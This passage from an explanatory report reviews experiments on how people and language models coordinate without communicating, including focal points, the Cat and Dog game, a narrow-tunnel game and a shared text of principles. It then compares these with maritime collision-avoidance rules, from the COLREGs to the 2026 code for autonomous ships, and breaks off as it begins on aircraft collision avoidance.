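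Agreeing is difficult when several deals are equally good. Le Pargneux and colleagues give the example of two cars that face each other and both want to turn right. Either could stop for the other. The researchers propose that people keep several possible agreements in mind, watch the partner for clues, and play their own part in whichever agreement seems most likely. If one car suddenly slows down, "you stop, I go" becomes the other driver's better guess.

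The researchers tested this by having pairs of people play 30 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, both players decided whether to press a button. In the version with fixed payoffs, a player who pressed alone got 7 points and the other got 3. If neither pressed, each got 1 point, and if both pressed, each lost 1. These payoffs rank in the same order as those at the tunnel, with pressing in place of going. Each player had a permanent colour, red or blue, and both saw the roll of a coloured die before choosing, so they could use the die like a traffic light.

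The first experiment had 118 usable participants and varied the payoffs from round to round. People pressed 72% of the time when the die showed their own colour, 45% when it showed their partner's and 58% when it showed yellow. Exactly one player pressed in 47.5% of pairs in the first round and 67.8% in the last. The first-round figure is close to the 50% success rate expected if both players press at random half the time.

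A second experiment, with usable data from 126 participants, kept the payoffs fixed and varied the colours of the die between groups. In 29 pairs, the players stuck to complementary strategies for most of the game. Nine of these pairs used the colours, nine took turns, and in eleven one player always pressed while the other never did. The researchers' model, in which people search for a tacit agreement, predicted 74% of choices, compared with 60% for a simple model of learning from rewards.

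These analyses were exploratory, and many participants seemed to press at random. Still, the results suggest that people can reach an agreement by trial and error even when their interests conflict. But this takes several rounds, and two cars at a tunnel may get only one. They would have to observe each other during a single approach, and a late change of speed is an unreliable clue if both cars slow down together.

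### What stands out to a language model

People share bodies, cities and habits that make some options obvious. Language models learn about these from text, which may not give them the same sense of what is obvious. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with existing data from people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The data covered 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. Participants either picked an answer freely, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to choose the same answer as a partner. The models faced the same choices 90 times per question, with the options in three different orders.

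The main comparison pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When picking freely, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Some of the failures are easy to understand. One Nottingham question offered five times of the week, and people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of prizes that included money, chocolate and a trophy, people chose money and models most often chose chocolate. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. That is a good choice if the partner can be expected to look for primes too.

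Aharon and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the prompt. The most effective was the "culture" prompt, in which they told the model that it and its partner were from Nottingham or Amsterdam and should decide as people from there would. The table shows the normalised coordination index when the aim was to match, with models pooled by family.

| Questions | People | Llama | Llama with "culture" | Qwen | Qwen with "culture" |
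|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

With the "culture" prompt, the score for the question about times of the week rose to 4.74 out of 5 because the models nearly always chose Saturday night. Part of the benefit may come from the extra information, since the original prompt said only that the partner was another language model. An agent in an urgent encounter may not know where its partner comes from.

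A high score also does not guarantee that models agree with people. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever came first in the list, which doesn't help if the partner's list is in another order. The "culture" prompt didn't help either. Another prompt, which recommended the option most unlike the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They then scored 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but a person and a model would usually have chosen differently.

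The problem also appeared in mixed groups. When the researchers combined human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B on the matching task, the normalised index was 0.87 lower than for people alone in Nottingham and 0.54 lower in Amsterdam. The "culture" prompt reduced these differences to 0.49 and 0.09.

More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher ones sometimes produced worse coordination. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. With the "culture" prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. Both choices make sense if the partner reasons the same way, but longer reasoning gives two partners more chances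 to diverge.

### Dividing things up without talking

Aharon and colleagues also tested the models in the Bargaining Table, a game where players' interests conflict. Two players each have one square on a nine-by-nine board, which also holds several disks worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two squares. If both assign a disk to the same square, the player who has that square gets the disk's value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. An obvious solution is to give each disk to the player whose square is nearer.

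The experiment paired the choices of language models with choices students had made in an earlier study. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that gives each disk to the nearer player. With a language model in the first player's role, the two sides earned 60.8 points in total, compared with 51.5 for two people. With a greedy program that claimed every disk in that role, the total was 26.4, and two greedy programs lost 41.6 points between them.

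Focal points worked better here than the skyscraper game would suggest. One possible reason is that the nearest-player rule gives each side some of the disks, so neither has to give up everything it wants. The penalty for a disagreement is also only a fifth of a disk's value. At the tunnel, by contrast, only one side can have the right of way, and a disagreement may cause a crash.

Using a larger model raised the combined payoff, but more reasoning did not. With the basic prompt, the human side averaged 18.8 points against GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 against GPT-oss-120B, while the models earned about 28.5 each. The nearest-player program still did better than the language model, with a total of 65.6 from the first seat. A designer who already knows which feature stands out can write it as a rule, so the model does not have to find it.

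### Whether similar models coordinate better

One might expect two agents that run on the same model to find the same focal point. Ballestero and colleagues tested this with 16 models, asking the same 12 open questions they had used with people, 50 times each. They also added a task in which the two players had to give different answers. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, so lower is better in the last column, which covers the added task.

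| Players | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Similar models coordinate better when they need the same answer. Much of this is simple resemblance, called primary algorithmic monoculture, since copies of a model agree 58% of the time without trying. Agreement rises to 72% when they change their answers in order to match, which is called strategic monoculture. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' free choices of a positive number but 78.8% of their choices when they were trying to match. Different models also matched more often when they tried to, so some focal points carry over from one maker's models to another's.

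Being similar makes it harder for agents to act differently when they need to. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a deterministic model will always fail to differ if they receive the same message. The models tested usually understood that they should choose something obscure, but chose the same obscure thing. Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers 93% of the time when trying to differ. Models that reason before answering did better at differing and about as well at matching. More randomness in the models' output also helped them differ, but made them worse at matching.

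In the tunnel, one car has to go while the other waits, so similarity is a disadvantage for two identical cars that can't tell which end they are at, because they tend to choose the same action. If each knows its direction, they can try to choose the same rule, such as "eastbound first", and similar models are good at making matching choices. A designer who wants to benefit from similarity therefore has to give the agents a difference that both can observe.

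### When opposite signals both seem natural

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied first meetings between language models in small games where it is easier to see what went wrong. One of them, Cat and Dog, has two players called Alice and Bob, with a wall between them. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both receive the same payoff. Alice has four choices:

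- end the game, for 1 point
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5 points
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, for free

If Alice has not ended the game, Bob then either guesses or declines to guess. A correct guess scores 10 points, a wrong guess scores −10, and declining scores 0.5.

If the players had agreed beforehand that the light means "cat", they would always score 10 points, and the opposite convention would work equally well. Strangers can't tell which convention the other has in mind, so guessing from the light scores 0 on average. Removing the wall scores −5 + 10 = 5 points whatever conventions the players believe in, so it is the best choice between strangers.

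Signalling would be better only if Alice had good reason to trust Bob to read the signal correctly. If Bob guesses right with probability *q*, signalling is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10, which is more than 5 only when *q* is above 75%.

Many models gambled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini recognised that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but reasoned that an action usually stands for the first option, so the light should mean "cat". GPT-5.2 decided that an active warning naturally meant "dog". It did not consider declining to guess, which would have avoided a loss of 10. Because both explanations are plausible, an agent cannot safely use either to predict what a stranger will do.

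Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently and could coordinate with itself, but other models were less consistent. When researchers repeatedly gave models the same position, some turned on the light whichever animal was there, so the light carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time in the normal game, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. It mostly turned on the light for both animals. It seems to have assumed that a copy would understand the signal, though it hadn't settled on a meaning.

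Wording also changed the models' choices when the payoffs stayed the same. Some models that wrote programs for the game used alphabetical order but wrongly put "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order may also reverse in translation, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Labels sometimes do help. In a similar game where the safe option was worth 8 points and a shared convention 10, programs from different models averaged 9.5. They paired A with 1 and C with 2, and no other order seemed as natural. In another game, one lever stood out for its higher payoff of 1.01 and another for its big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

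### The narrow tunnel

Hayler and colleagues also built a version of the tunnel. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and must swap places, but the middle tile has room for only one. They move at the same time, and each can go left, go right or stay. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. They lose a point every turn.

Models that chose their moves turn by turn coordinated well with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.6 points and never scored −20 or worse, which counted as failure. GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9 and failed 2% of the time. These agents could see what had happened and try something else, and they lost only a turn when they clashed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would do in a tunnel where the first clash is a collision.

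Models also wrote a complete program for both roles before the game started, which is closer to how a carmaker would set a car's behaviour. On average, a program scored −11.5 when it played both sides. Programs from different models scored −21.8 together. Separate programs from the same model did no better, at −24.2, because each attempt at writing the program could assign the roles differently. Scores varied widely between models. Separate programs by GPT-5.2 scored −5.7 together, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 scored −68.3 and failed in two thirds of games.

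Newer models do not consistently handle first meetings better, at least in Cat and Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% of trials at low reasoning and 11% at high, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% to 74% and Grok 4.5's from 26% to 49%. But the smaller GPT-5 mini's score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning to 0.9 at high, because it more often imagined a convention and assumed its partner would share it. In a later set of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the guaranteed 5 points as Alice with all four partners, though it played only five games with each.

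### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a short shared text of principles, called a coordination-friendly definition. Under their handwritten version, an agent must avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It must check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether the players could swap the roles it has in mind. Training methods such as Other-Play and off-belief learning are meant to produce similar caution, but the text only needs to be added to the prompt.

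With the text, four models from different companies scored exactly 5 points in every pairing in Cat and Dog, compared with an average of about 3.3 without it. Examples of good play from other games raised the average only to about 4.3, though each pairing had just five games. The next table shows results in several games for models that chose their moves turn by turn and played with copies of themselves. The ten-round game is a repeated version of Cat and Dog with different labels. In the bridge game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn.

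| Game | Model | Score without text | Score with text | Failures without text | Failures with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.8 | 5.0 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round game | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten-round game | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
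| Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | −13.7 | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.6 | −5.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow tunnel | GPT-5.2 | −8.9 | −8.4 | 2% | 2% |

In the ten-round game, agents without the text could try a signal, see whether it worked and use the result in the remaining rounds. Agents given the text took the guaranteed 5 points in all ten rounds, giving up nearly half of what Grok had been earning without it. Hayler and colleagues consider this caution better than relying on a convention that may not exist. That is reasonable when a mistake is serious, but wasteful when one bad round does little harm.

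At the bridge, Grok's average score improved greatly because the bridge collapsed less often, but more games counted as failures because each agent waited for the other to step on. One agent has to go first at a bridge or a tunnel, and either could, so an instruction to avoid roles that the players could swap doesn't settle who goes first. In the tunnel, the text improved the average score between different models' programs from −21.8 to −16.0, but not the score between separate programs from the same model.

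The researchers also had a language model improve the text by testing versions in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The resulting text is about two thirds shorter and tells agents to prefer actions that are reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten version did, and it produced modest gains when programs from different models played together. Neither version improved scores in a small form of the card game Hanabi.

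A shared text of this kind is itself a pre-agreed convention. It can cover games its authors never saw, because it describes how agents should reason about an unfamiliar situation and leaves the choice of action to them. But all the developers have to adopt it, and they could agree at the same time on who goes first at a tunnel.

### When salience can replace a written rule

The worse the result of a mismatch, the more reliable a focal point must be. Like the driver at the defective traffic light, a car that relies on "eastbound first" standing out needs to be 88% sure that the other will wait, or 98.5% sure if a crash loses 200 points. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, different models matched in 53% of attempts, and even the number 1 made up only 79% of answers. Naming a number is a different task from choosing a right of way, but nothing in these experiments suggests that strangers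 would reliably reach 98.5%.

Salience can replace a rule when a mismatch does little harm and the agents want the same outcome. Two coding agents that need a name for a shared folder can both choose the obvious one, and rename the folder if their choices differ. Salience can also work when a safe action is available, as long as the agents take it whenever they are unsure about the focal point. Removing the wall in Cat and Dog is such an action. Waiting at the tunnel is also safe, but if both cars wait every time, neither gets through.

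Agents need a written rule when they must take opposite roles, when each would prefer the better role, or when a wrong guess could cause a collision. They also need one when too many things stand out. If one car reaches the tunnel first but the other is carrying a patient, two sensible programs could weigh these facts differently, so the rule has to rank them.

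## Right-of-way rules at sea

Ships have had internationally recognised rules for avoiding one another since 1840, as Kemp notes in *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea* (1973). The current set is the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, which mariners call the COLREGs. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* gives the text with later amendments. Officers who have never met can use these rules to work out which ship should turn, and which way, without speaking to each other.

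### One crossing, step by step

Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west on a clear day, both under engine power at 15 knots. Each is 3 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will collide in 12 minutes if neither changes course or speed.

The officers first have to notice the danger. A's officer takes a compass bearing of B and gets 045°, or north-east. A minute later B is closer but the bearing is still 045°. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, and an officer in any doubt must assume that the risk exists. B's officer can run the same test on A and will get a steady 225°.

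Next they classify the encounter. A ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5° behind that ship's beam, the direction straight out from its side (Rule 13). Two power-driven ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses are meeting head-on (Rule 14). Any other encounter between two power-driven ships with a risk of collision is a crossing (Rule 15), so A and B are crossing.

The type of encounter determines the roles. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. B is 45° to the right of A's bow, and A is 45° to the left of B's, so A is the give-way ship. B is the stand-on ship, which must keep its course and speed. An overtaking ship always gives way. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard and pass left side to left side.

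Kemp explains why the rules rely on geometry. Like the cars at the tunnel, two ships on a collision course usually need a feature that tells them apart. Roads provide one, but the open sea doesn't. An early naval rule made the ship with the junior commander give way, which worked within a fleet but would be useless between strangers. Sailing ships used the direction of the wind. The modern crossing rule uses the other ship's direction relative to one's own bow, which each officer can observe. When two ships meet exactly head-on, each is directly ahead of the other, so direction can't give them different roles. The rules instead require both to turn to starboard, which works when both ships do the same thing.

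The overtaking rule depends only on the overtaking ship's bearing from the ship ahead. The officer ahead can check this easily, but the officer behind may be unsure and must then assume that their own ship is overtaking. A later change in bearing does not turn the encounter into a crossing, so the roles can't swap partway through.

Rule 16 now requires A to take early and substantial action, and Rule 15 requires it to avoid crossing ahead of B if circumstances allow. A can turn to starboard and pass behind B. The table shows how close the ships would come, in nautical miles, if A turned instantly and B held its course. The last column shows how much the bearing between them would change in the first minute after a turn made 12 minutes before the collision would have occurred.

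| A's turn | 12 minutes before | 6 minutes before | 3 minutes before | Change in bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.5° |
| 30° | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.7° |
| 60° | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 3.6° |

Waiting until half the time has gone halves the distance. Real ships take time to turn, so their margins would be smaller.

A large turn also lets B's officer see what A is doing. Under Rule 8, a change must be big enough for the other ship to notice by eye or radar, and ships should avoid a succession of small changes. B's officer could easily mistake a shift of half a degree for a measurement error, but would probably notice one of 3.6°. Unlike a radio message, this signal needs no shared language and can't go to the wrong ship.

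### The stand-on ship's dilemma

B's steady course gives A something to plan around, but B can't hold it forever if A does nothing. Rule 17 sets out B's duties in stages:

1. B must keep its course and speed.
2. B may act alone once it becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action.
3. B must act once the ships are so close that A alone cannot prevent the collision.

During the second stage, a power-driven ship in a crossing must not turn to port (left) for a ship on its own port side if it can avoid doing so, because the other ship may turn to starboard at the same time. In the example, suppose that 12 minutes before the collision, B stops waiting for A to give way and turns 60° to port, just as A finally turns 60° to starboard. The turns cancel out, and the ships are still on a collision course with less than 9 minutes left. If B had turned 60° to starboard instead, they would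 have passed 3.7 miles apart.

Slowing down can cause the same problem, and Rule 17 does not forbid it in the second stage. If A turns 30° to pass behind B while B slows to 5.5 knots, B will still be in A's path when A gets there.

Waiting too long may leave B without a good manoeuvre, but B may also spoil one that A was about to make if it moves too early. Versions of the rule before 1972 had no middle stage, so the stand-on ship had to hold its course until the give-way ship could no longer avoid the collision alone. The current rule allows earlier action but doesn't specify the distance or time at which each stage begins. To know when the third stage starts, B's officer has to estimate how quickly A can turn.

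### Ship types, fog and immediate danger

Rule 18 ranks ships mainly by how well they can manoeuvre, because a rule based only on their positions could require a ship to give way when it is unable to. An ordinary power-driven ship gives way to a sailing ship, to one fishing with gear that limits its movement, to one whose work restricts it, such as a cable-layer, and to one that is "not under command", for example because its steering has failed. A sailing ship gives way to the last three, and a separate rule covers encounters between sailing ships. An overtaking ship must keep clear whatever its type.

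Ships show lights at night and shapes by day to indicate their type. Kemp objected in 1973 that ranking ships by type works only if each officer recognises the other ship's type, which radar couldn't reveal, and that it doesn't settle which of two ships of the same type should give way. The rules still need the crossing rule to break such ties.

In fog, Rule 19 removes the stand-on role for ships that can't see each other. A ship that detects another by radar alone must decide whether a dangerous encounter is developing and, if so, act in ample time. As far as possible, it should avoid turning to port for a ship forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship, and avoid turning towards a ship on or behind its beam. If it hears a fog signal that seems to come from ahead, it must usually slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course.

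The change makes sense because a stand-on ship relies on the other ship having seen it. In fog, ship A may have ship B on radar while B has not detected A. Rule 19 makes both ships responsible for acting and directs them towards turns that are unlikely to cancel each other out.

Rule 2 covers cases that the other rules handle badly. Officers must allow for special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from those rules "to avoid immediate danger". Obeying a rule also doesn't excuse a lack of ordinary seamanlike care. But exceptions make ships harder to predict, so an officer who invoked Rule 2 whenever another manoeuvre looked slightly better would undermine the convention.

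### When officers read the same encounter differently

The rules give no numbers for many important terms, including "ample time", "safe distance" and "nearly reciprocal" courses. Two competent officers can therefore classify the same encounter differently.

Suppose two ships approach each other on courses about 10° short of exactly opposite. The officer on the ship that has the other slightly to its right thinks they are meeting head-on, so this officer turns a little to starboard and expects the other ship to do the same. The other officer thinks they are crossing and keeps course and speed. Turning to starboard is correct in both situations, but the turn may be too small because the first officer is counting on the second ship to turn too.

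A disagreement about whether any risk exists is more dangerous. Suppose two ships on exactly opposite courses are 4 miles apart, each making 15 knots, and will pass right side to right side with half a mile between them. One officer considers this safe and holds course. The other is in doubt, assumes a head-on encounter as Rule 14 requires, and turns to starboard. A turn of about 14° by one ship, or 7° by each, would put them on a collision course. A decisive 40° turn by one ship would take it across the other's bow with 0.9 miles to spare.

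In a literature review, *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data* (Rowell, 2020) reports that experienced mariners behave predictably when ships meet directly head-on, but differ in how they respond when the ships are initially on course to pass right side to right side.

Traffic routes can add to the confusion. In the Nautical Institute's *Understanding COLREGS* (2002), a pilot describes a buoy where ships steering about 155° meet ships steering about 221° towards the Dover Strait, and says officers there might rightly be confused about which should give way. At equal speeds, the ship on 221° has the other on its starboard side and must give way. But the ship on 221° is also following the main route, and an officer might expect traffic joining from the side to wait, as on a road. Under Rule 10, using a traffic lane doesn't relieve a ship of its duties under the other rules.

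### Three ships with conflicting duties

The crossing rule assigns duties between two ships at a time. These duties can conflict when a third ship arrives.

Imagine three power-driven ships, each 3 miles from the same point and heading for it at 15 knots. A comes from the south, B from the north-east and C from the north-west. A sees B 30° to the right of its bow and C 30° to the left. Because the arrangement is symmetrical, every ship has one other to its right and one to its left:

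| Ship | Must give way to | Must stand on for |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | B |

No ship can fully meet both duties by changing its course or speed. If all three hold course and speed, they collide in 12 minutes. If all three turn 30° to starboard, they pass around the centre like cars on a roundabout and stay at least 2.6 miles apart, although each breaks its duty to hold course for the ship on its left. Even if one of them fails to turn, no pair comes closer than about 1.3 miles.

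The ships can create a new risk of collision if they choose different solutions. Suppose C turns 30° to starboard to pass behind A, while A stops to let B go by, which is a normal way to yield. C is now heading straight for A, and would reach it in about 21 minutes if A could stop at once. C has time to correct this, but a correction could disrupt whatever it has arranged with B.

The same problem arises in ship-steering software. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that works out, for each nearby ship, which velocities of its own ship would lead to a collision if the other ship held its course and speed. It uses the encounter type to decide on which side to pass. Among the velocities that satisfy every constraint, it chooses the one closest to what it would use in open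 water. If no velocity does, it stops the ship.

In simulated encounters with several ships, the planner produced safe manoeuvres that followed the rules. Stopping is a sensible fallback when others have room to react, but it could surprise a ship such as C that had planned around A's movement. The planner also assumes that other ships hold their velocity, which is reasonable for a stand-on ship in its first stage but less so for ships with conflicting duties.

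### A rival scheme without roles

In 1960 E. S. Calvert proposed another way to avoid collisions, and S. H. Hollingdale of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment worked out the mathematics the following year. When two ships are on a collision course, the line between them, called the sight line, doesn't rotate, so the compass bearing from one to the other stays constant. In Calvert's method both ships manoeuvre, with neither designated to give way. Each does so in a way that would make the sight line rotate anticlockwise even if the other ship did nothing.

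The method can be derived from the rate at which the sight line turns clockwise:

rotation rate = (*v* sin *β* + *w*) / *R*

Here *v* is one's own speed, *β* is the other ship's direction measured clockwise from one's own bow, *w* is the other ship's clockwise speed across the sight line, and *R* is the distance between the ships. On a collision course, *v* sin *β* and *w* sum to zero. To make the sight line rotate anticlockwise, a ship has to reduce *v* sin *β*.

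In the original crossing, *β* is 45° for A, so *v* sin *β* is 10.6 knots and *w* is −10.6. If A turns 60° to starboard, *β* becomes −15° and *v* sin *β* falls to −3.9, so the line rotates anticlockwise. For B, the same turn changes *β* from −45° to −105° and lowers *v* sin *β* from −10.6 to −14.5, which also rotates the line anticlockwise. The effects add up, so the ships pass 3.7 miles apart when both turn and 2.1 miles apart when only A does.

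More generally, a moderate turn to starboard works if the other ship is forward of the beam, and a turn to port works if it is behind the beam. A ship can also slow down for a ship on its right or speed up for one on its left. Hollingdale (1961), in *The Mathematics of Collision Avoidance in Two Dimensions*, proved that a simple set of manoeuvres is the only one that meets all his requirements, and that it always turns a collision into a miss of at least a specified distance. Choosing anticlockwise is as arbitrary as choosing "eastbound first" at the tunnel.

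The older "larboard helm" rule, in force from 1840 to 1862, assigned no roles and was less successful. It required steamships on a collision course to turn to starboard regardless of the geometry. In Kemp's example, two ships travelling at 10 and 15 knots would collide in 30 minutes, but if both turn to starboard, they collide in 15. A starboard turn can rotate the sight line either way, depending on the other ship's direction, so the effects of two such turns can cancel out. Calvert and Hollingdale's scheme avoids this by specifying which way the sight line should rotate instead of which way each ship should turn.

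The scheme removes the stand-on dilemma, because neither ship has to wait for the other and one ship's manoeuvre still works if the other does nothing. But both ships have to leave their course when it would often be enough for one to do so. Ships that are already passing safely with the line rotating clockwise, as in the half-mile example, also have to go through a collision course to reverse the rotation. And if a faster ship is closing from behind on the left, a ship following the formula has to speed up or turn to port, towards the other ship. Under Rule 19, ships should avoid that turn.

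### What mariners do in a crossing

*Behaviour Patterns in Crossing Situations* (Kemp, 2009) reported radar-simulator experiments from about thirty years earlier. Most participants had kept watch on ships for at least six years, while a smaller group had never been to sea and didn't know the rules. Each faced a ship approaching at right angles, on course to collide in 33 minutes.

| Participants | Other ship on | Turned to starboard | Turned to port | Changed speed only |
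|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Right | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Novices | Left | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Mariners | Right | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Mariners | Left | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Novices tended to turn towards the approaching ship to pass behind it. Nearly every mariner did the same when the ship was on the right, where this natural reaction matches the rules. But 9 of the 23 mariners also turned towards a ship on the left, which goes against the rules.

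More experienced mariners were less likely to follow the rules for fog when the other ship was on the left. Kemp counted turning to starboard or slowing down as following the rules, and turning to port or speeding up as going against them. Among mariners with less than 12 years of experience, 8 out of 10 followed the rules, compared with 3 of the 13 with more experience. Kemp suggests that turning to port ends the encounter sooner, and that officers' relief each time they do it without a collision reinforces the habit.

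In 37.5% of random pairings of these mariners, one from each side of a crossing, the officer with the other ship on the right would turn to starboard and the other officer would turn to port. These turns can cancel out. This is not a collision rate, because officers turn at different times and by different amounts and would normally correct a failed manoeuvre. The groups were small, and the participants saw only a radar screen. Still, a stand-on ship's software should not assume that an experienced human will follow the rules.

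Kemp published the results because they bear on a proposal by the nineteenth-century naval officer Philip Colomb, which John Wilde Crosbie had revived. Under it, either ship could act, but a ship that acted would have to avoid passing ahead of the other. This would allow the natural reaction on both sides, but also the two 60° turns that cancelled out earlier. Crosbie believed such conflicts would be rare and easy to resolve, but offered no experimental evidence. Kemp recommended testing the proposal but did not endorse it, and doubted countries would ever agree on such a radical change.

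Calvert and Hollingdale's scheme has the opposite strengths. The two ships' turns reinforce each other, but an officer who sees a ship on the left has to turn away from it, which goes against most novices' instinct. Software doesn't have this instinct, but it will meet ships steered by officers who do.

### Separating the traffic

Phillip Belcher argued in 2002 that better wording can't solve these problems because no rule can specify every condition for its own use. Officers always have to interpret the rule and guess how others will interpret it. He concluded that the only way to manage the risk successfully is to keep opposing streams of traffic apart. His *Rule following behaviour in collision avoidance* (2007) examined how officers manage collision risk in the Dover Strait.

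Separating traffic by direction makes coordination problems less frequent and easier to solve. Two ships at 15 knots approach each other at 30 knots when they meet head-on, but at 7.8 knots if their courses differ by 30°. Ships travelling in roughly the same direction therefore have much more time to sort out a misunderstanding.

*The COLREGS* (2002), written from a mariner's viewpoint, attributes the rules' problems to excessive wording, needless complications and vague terms, and instead proposes rewriting the rules more clearly. This would help with some of the disagreements above. For instance, a fixed angle for "nearly reciprocal" would leave less to opinion, although measurements from two ships could still differ near the limit. But rewording Rule 15 wouldn't resolve the three-ship example, because the ships' duties conflict even when everyone understands them.

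Evidence from Puget Sound, on the US Pacific coast, gives some support to both sides. Rowell searched ship-tracking data for close encounters and found none. Cargo ships kept to their separate lanes, and many passed ships in the opposite lane at a distance of 2.5 to 3 miles. But separate lanes could not eliminate crossings, because most ferry routes there cross the lanes. Ferries took longer routes to stay clear of cargo ships.

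The ferries also followed informal rules that differed from the written ones. They crossed lanes at angles other than the recommended right angle, and often passed oncoming ships right side to right side. Rowell suggests that this stayed safe because the ferry captains and local pilots knew one another's habits. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the tracks show only where the ships went, not what their officers expected. The informal rules would be a problem for an autonomous ship that had learned only the written ones.

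Kemp's thesis raises a more basic doubt about how much formal rules contribute. He calculated that ships in the Dover Strait collided about a thousandth as often as they would if they moved at random, like molecules in a gas. Pedestrians crossing an open concourse avoid collisions about as well without formal rules. But they can coordinate much later than ships because they can stop within a step or two and a bump rarely hurts anyone.

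### Rules for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first global code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

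The code keeps the existing convention, so an autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs. It has no privilege over conventional ships, so it gets no special place in the ranking of ship types. Its navigation system should be able to take timely action under the COLREGs without creating another intolerable risk. People in control of navigation must be able to override the system immediately. If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to other ships.

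Keeping the same rules makes sense while most ships have human crews. If only autonomous ships used a better convention, it could be worse than having none when they met crewed ships, as with the two fleets that had opposite rules at the tunnel.

But the code also keeps the ambiguities of the COLREGs. Its section on avoiding collisions gives no distance or time for "timely" action and no order of priority for conflicting duties. Shipowners or developers agree on the approval criteria with the country where the ship is registered. Suppose one country approves software that gives way when the other ship is 3 miles off, while another approves software that treats a ship as failing to comply if it hasn't turned by 4 miles. Each program could pass its own tests. But whenever a ship running the first program had to give way to one running the second, the stand-on ship would act before the give-way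 ship had started to turn.

The navigation chapter also doesn't settle whether a camera image counts as seeing another ship. Under Rule 3, ships are in sight of each other only when one can be observed visually from the other. If an autonomous ship treats another ship as out of sight, it will apply Rule 19 and plan for both ships to act, while the other ship's officer may see the autonomous ship clearly and hold course and speed.

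It is also unclear who should make the judgements that Rule 2 calls for. The master remains responsible for the ship, even when ashore. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) analyses a late draft of the code and argues that its requirement for human oversight is hard to reconcile with its definition of autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention. A remote operator may have time to step in if the software raises the alarm when two ships are 12 minutes apart, but not if it does so only in the last minute.

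## Coordinated climb and descend orders between aircraft

A ship can show what it is doing by turning early and sharply, because the officer on the other ship has minutes to watch. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so their pilots may have only seconds to react. Airliners therefore carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft with its main version, TCAS II, are about to collide, their computers exchange a short radio message and order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

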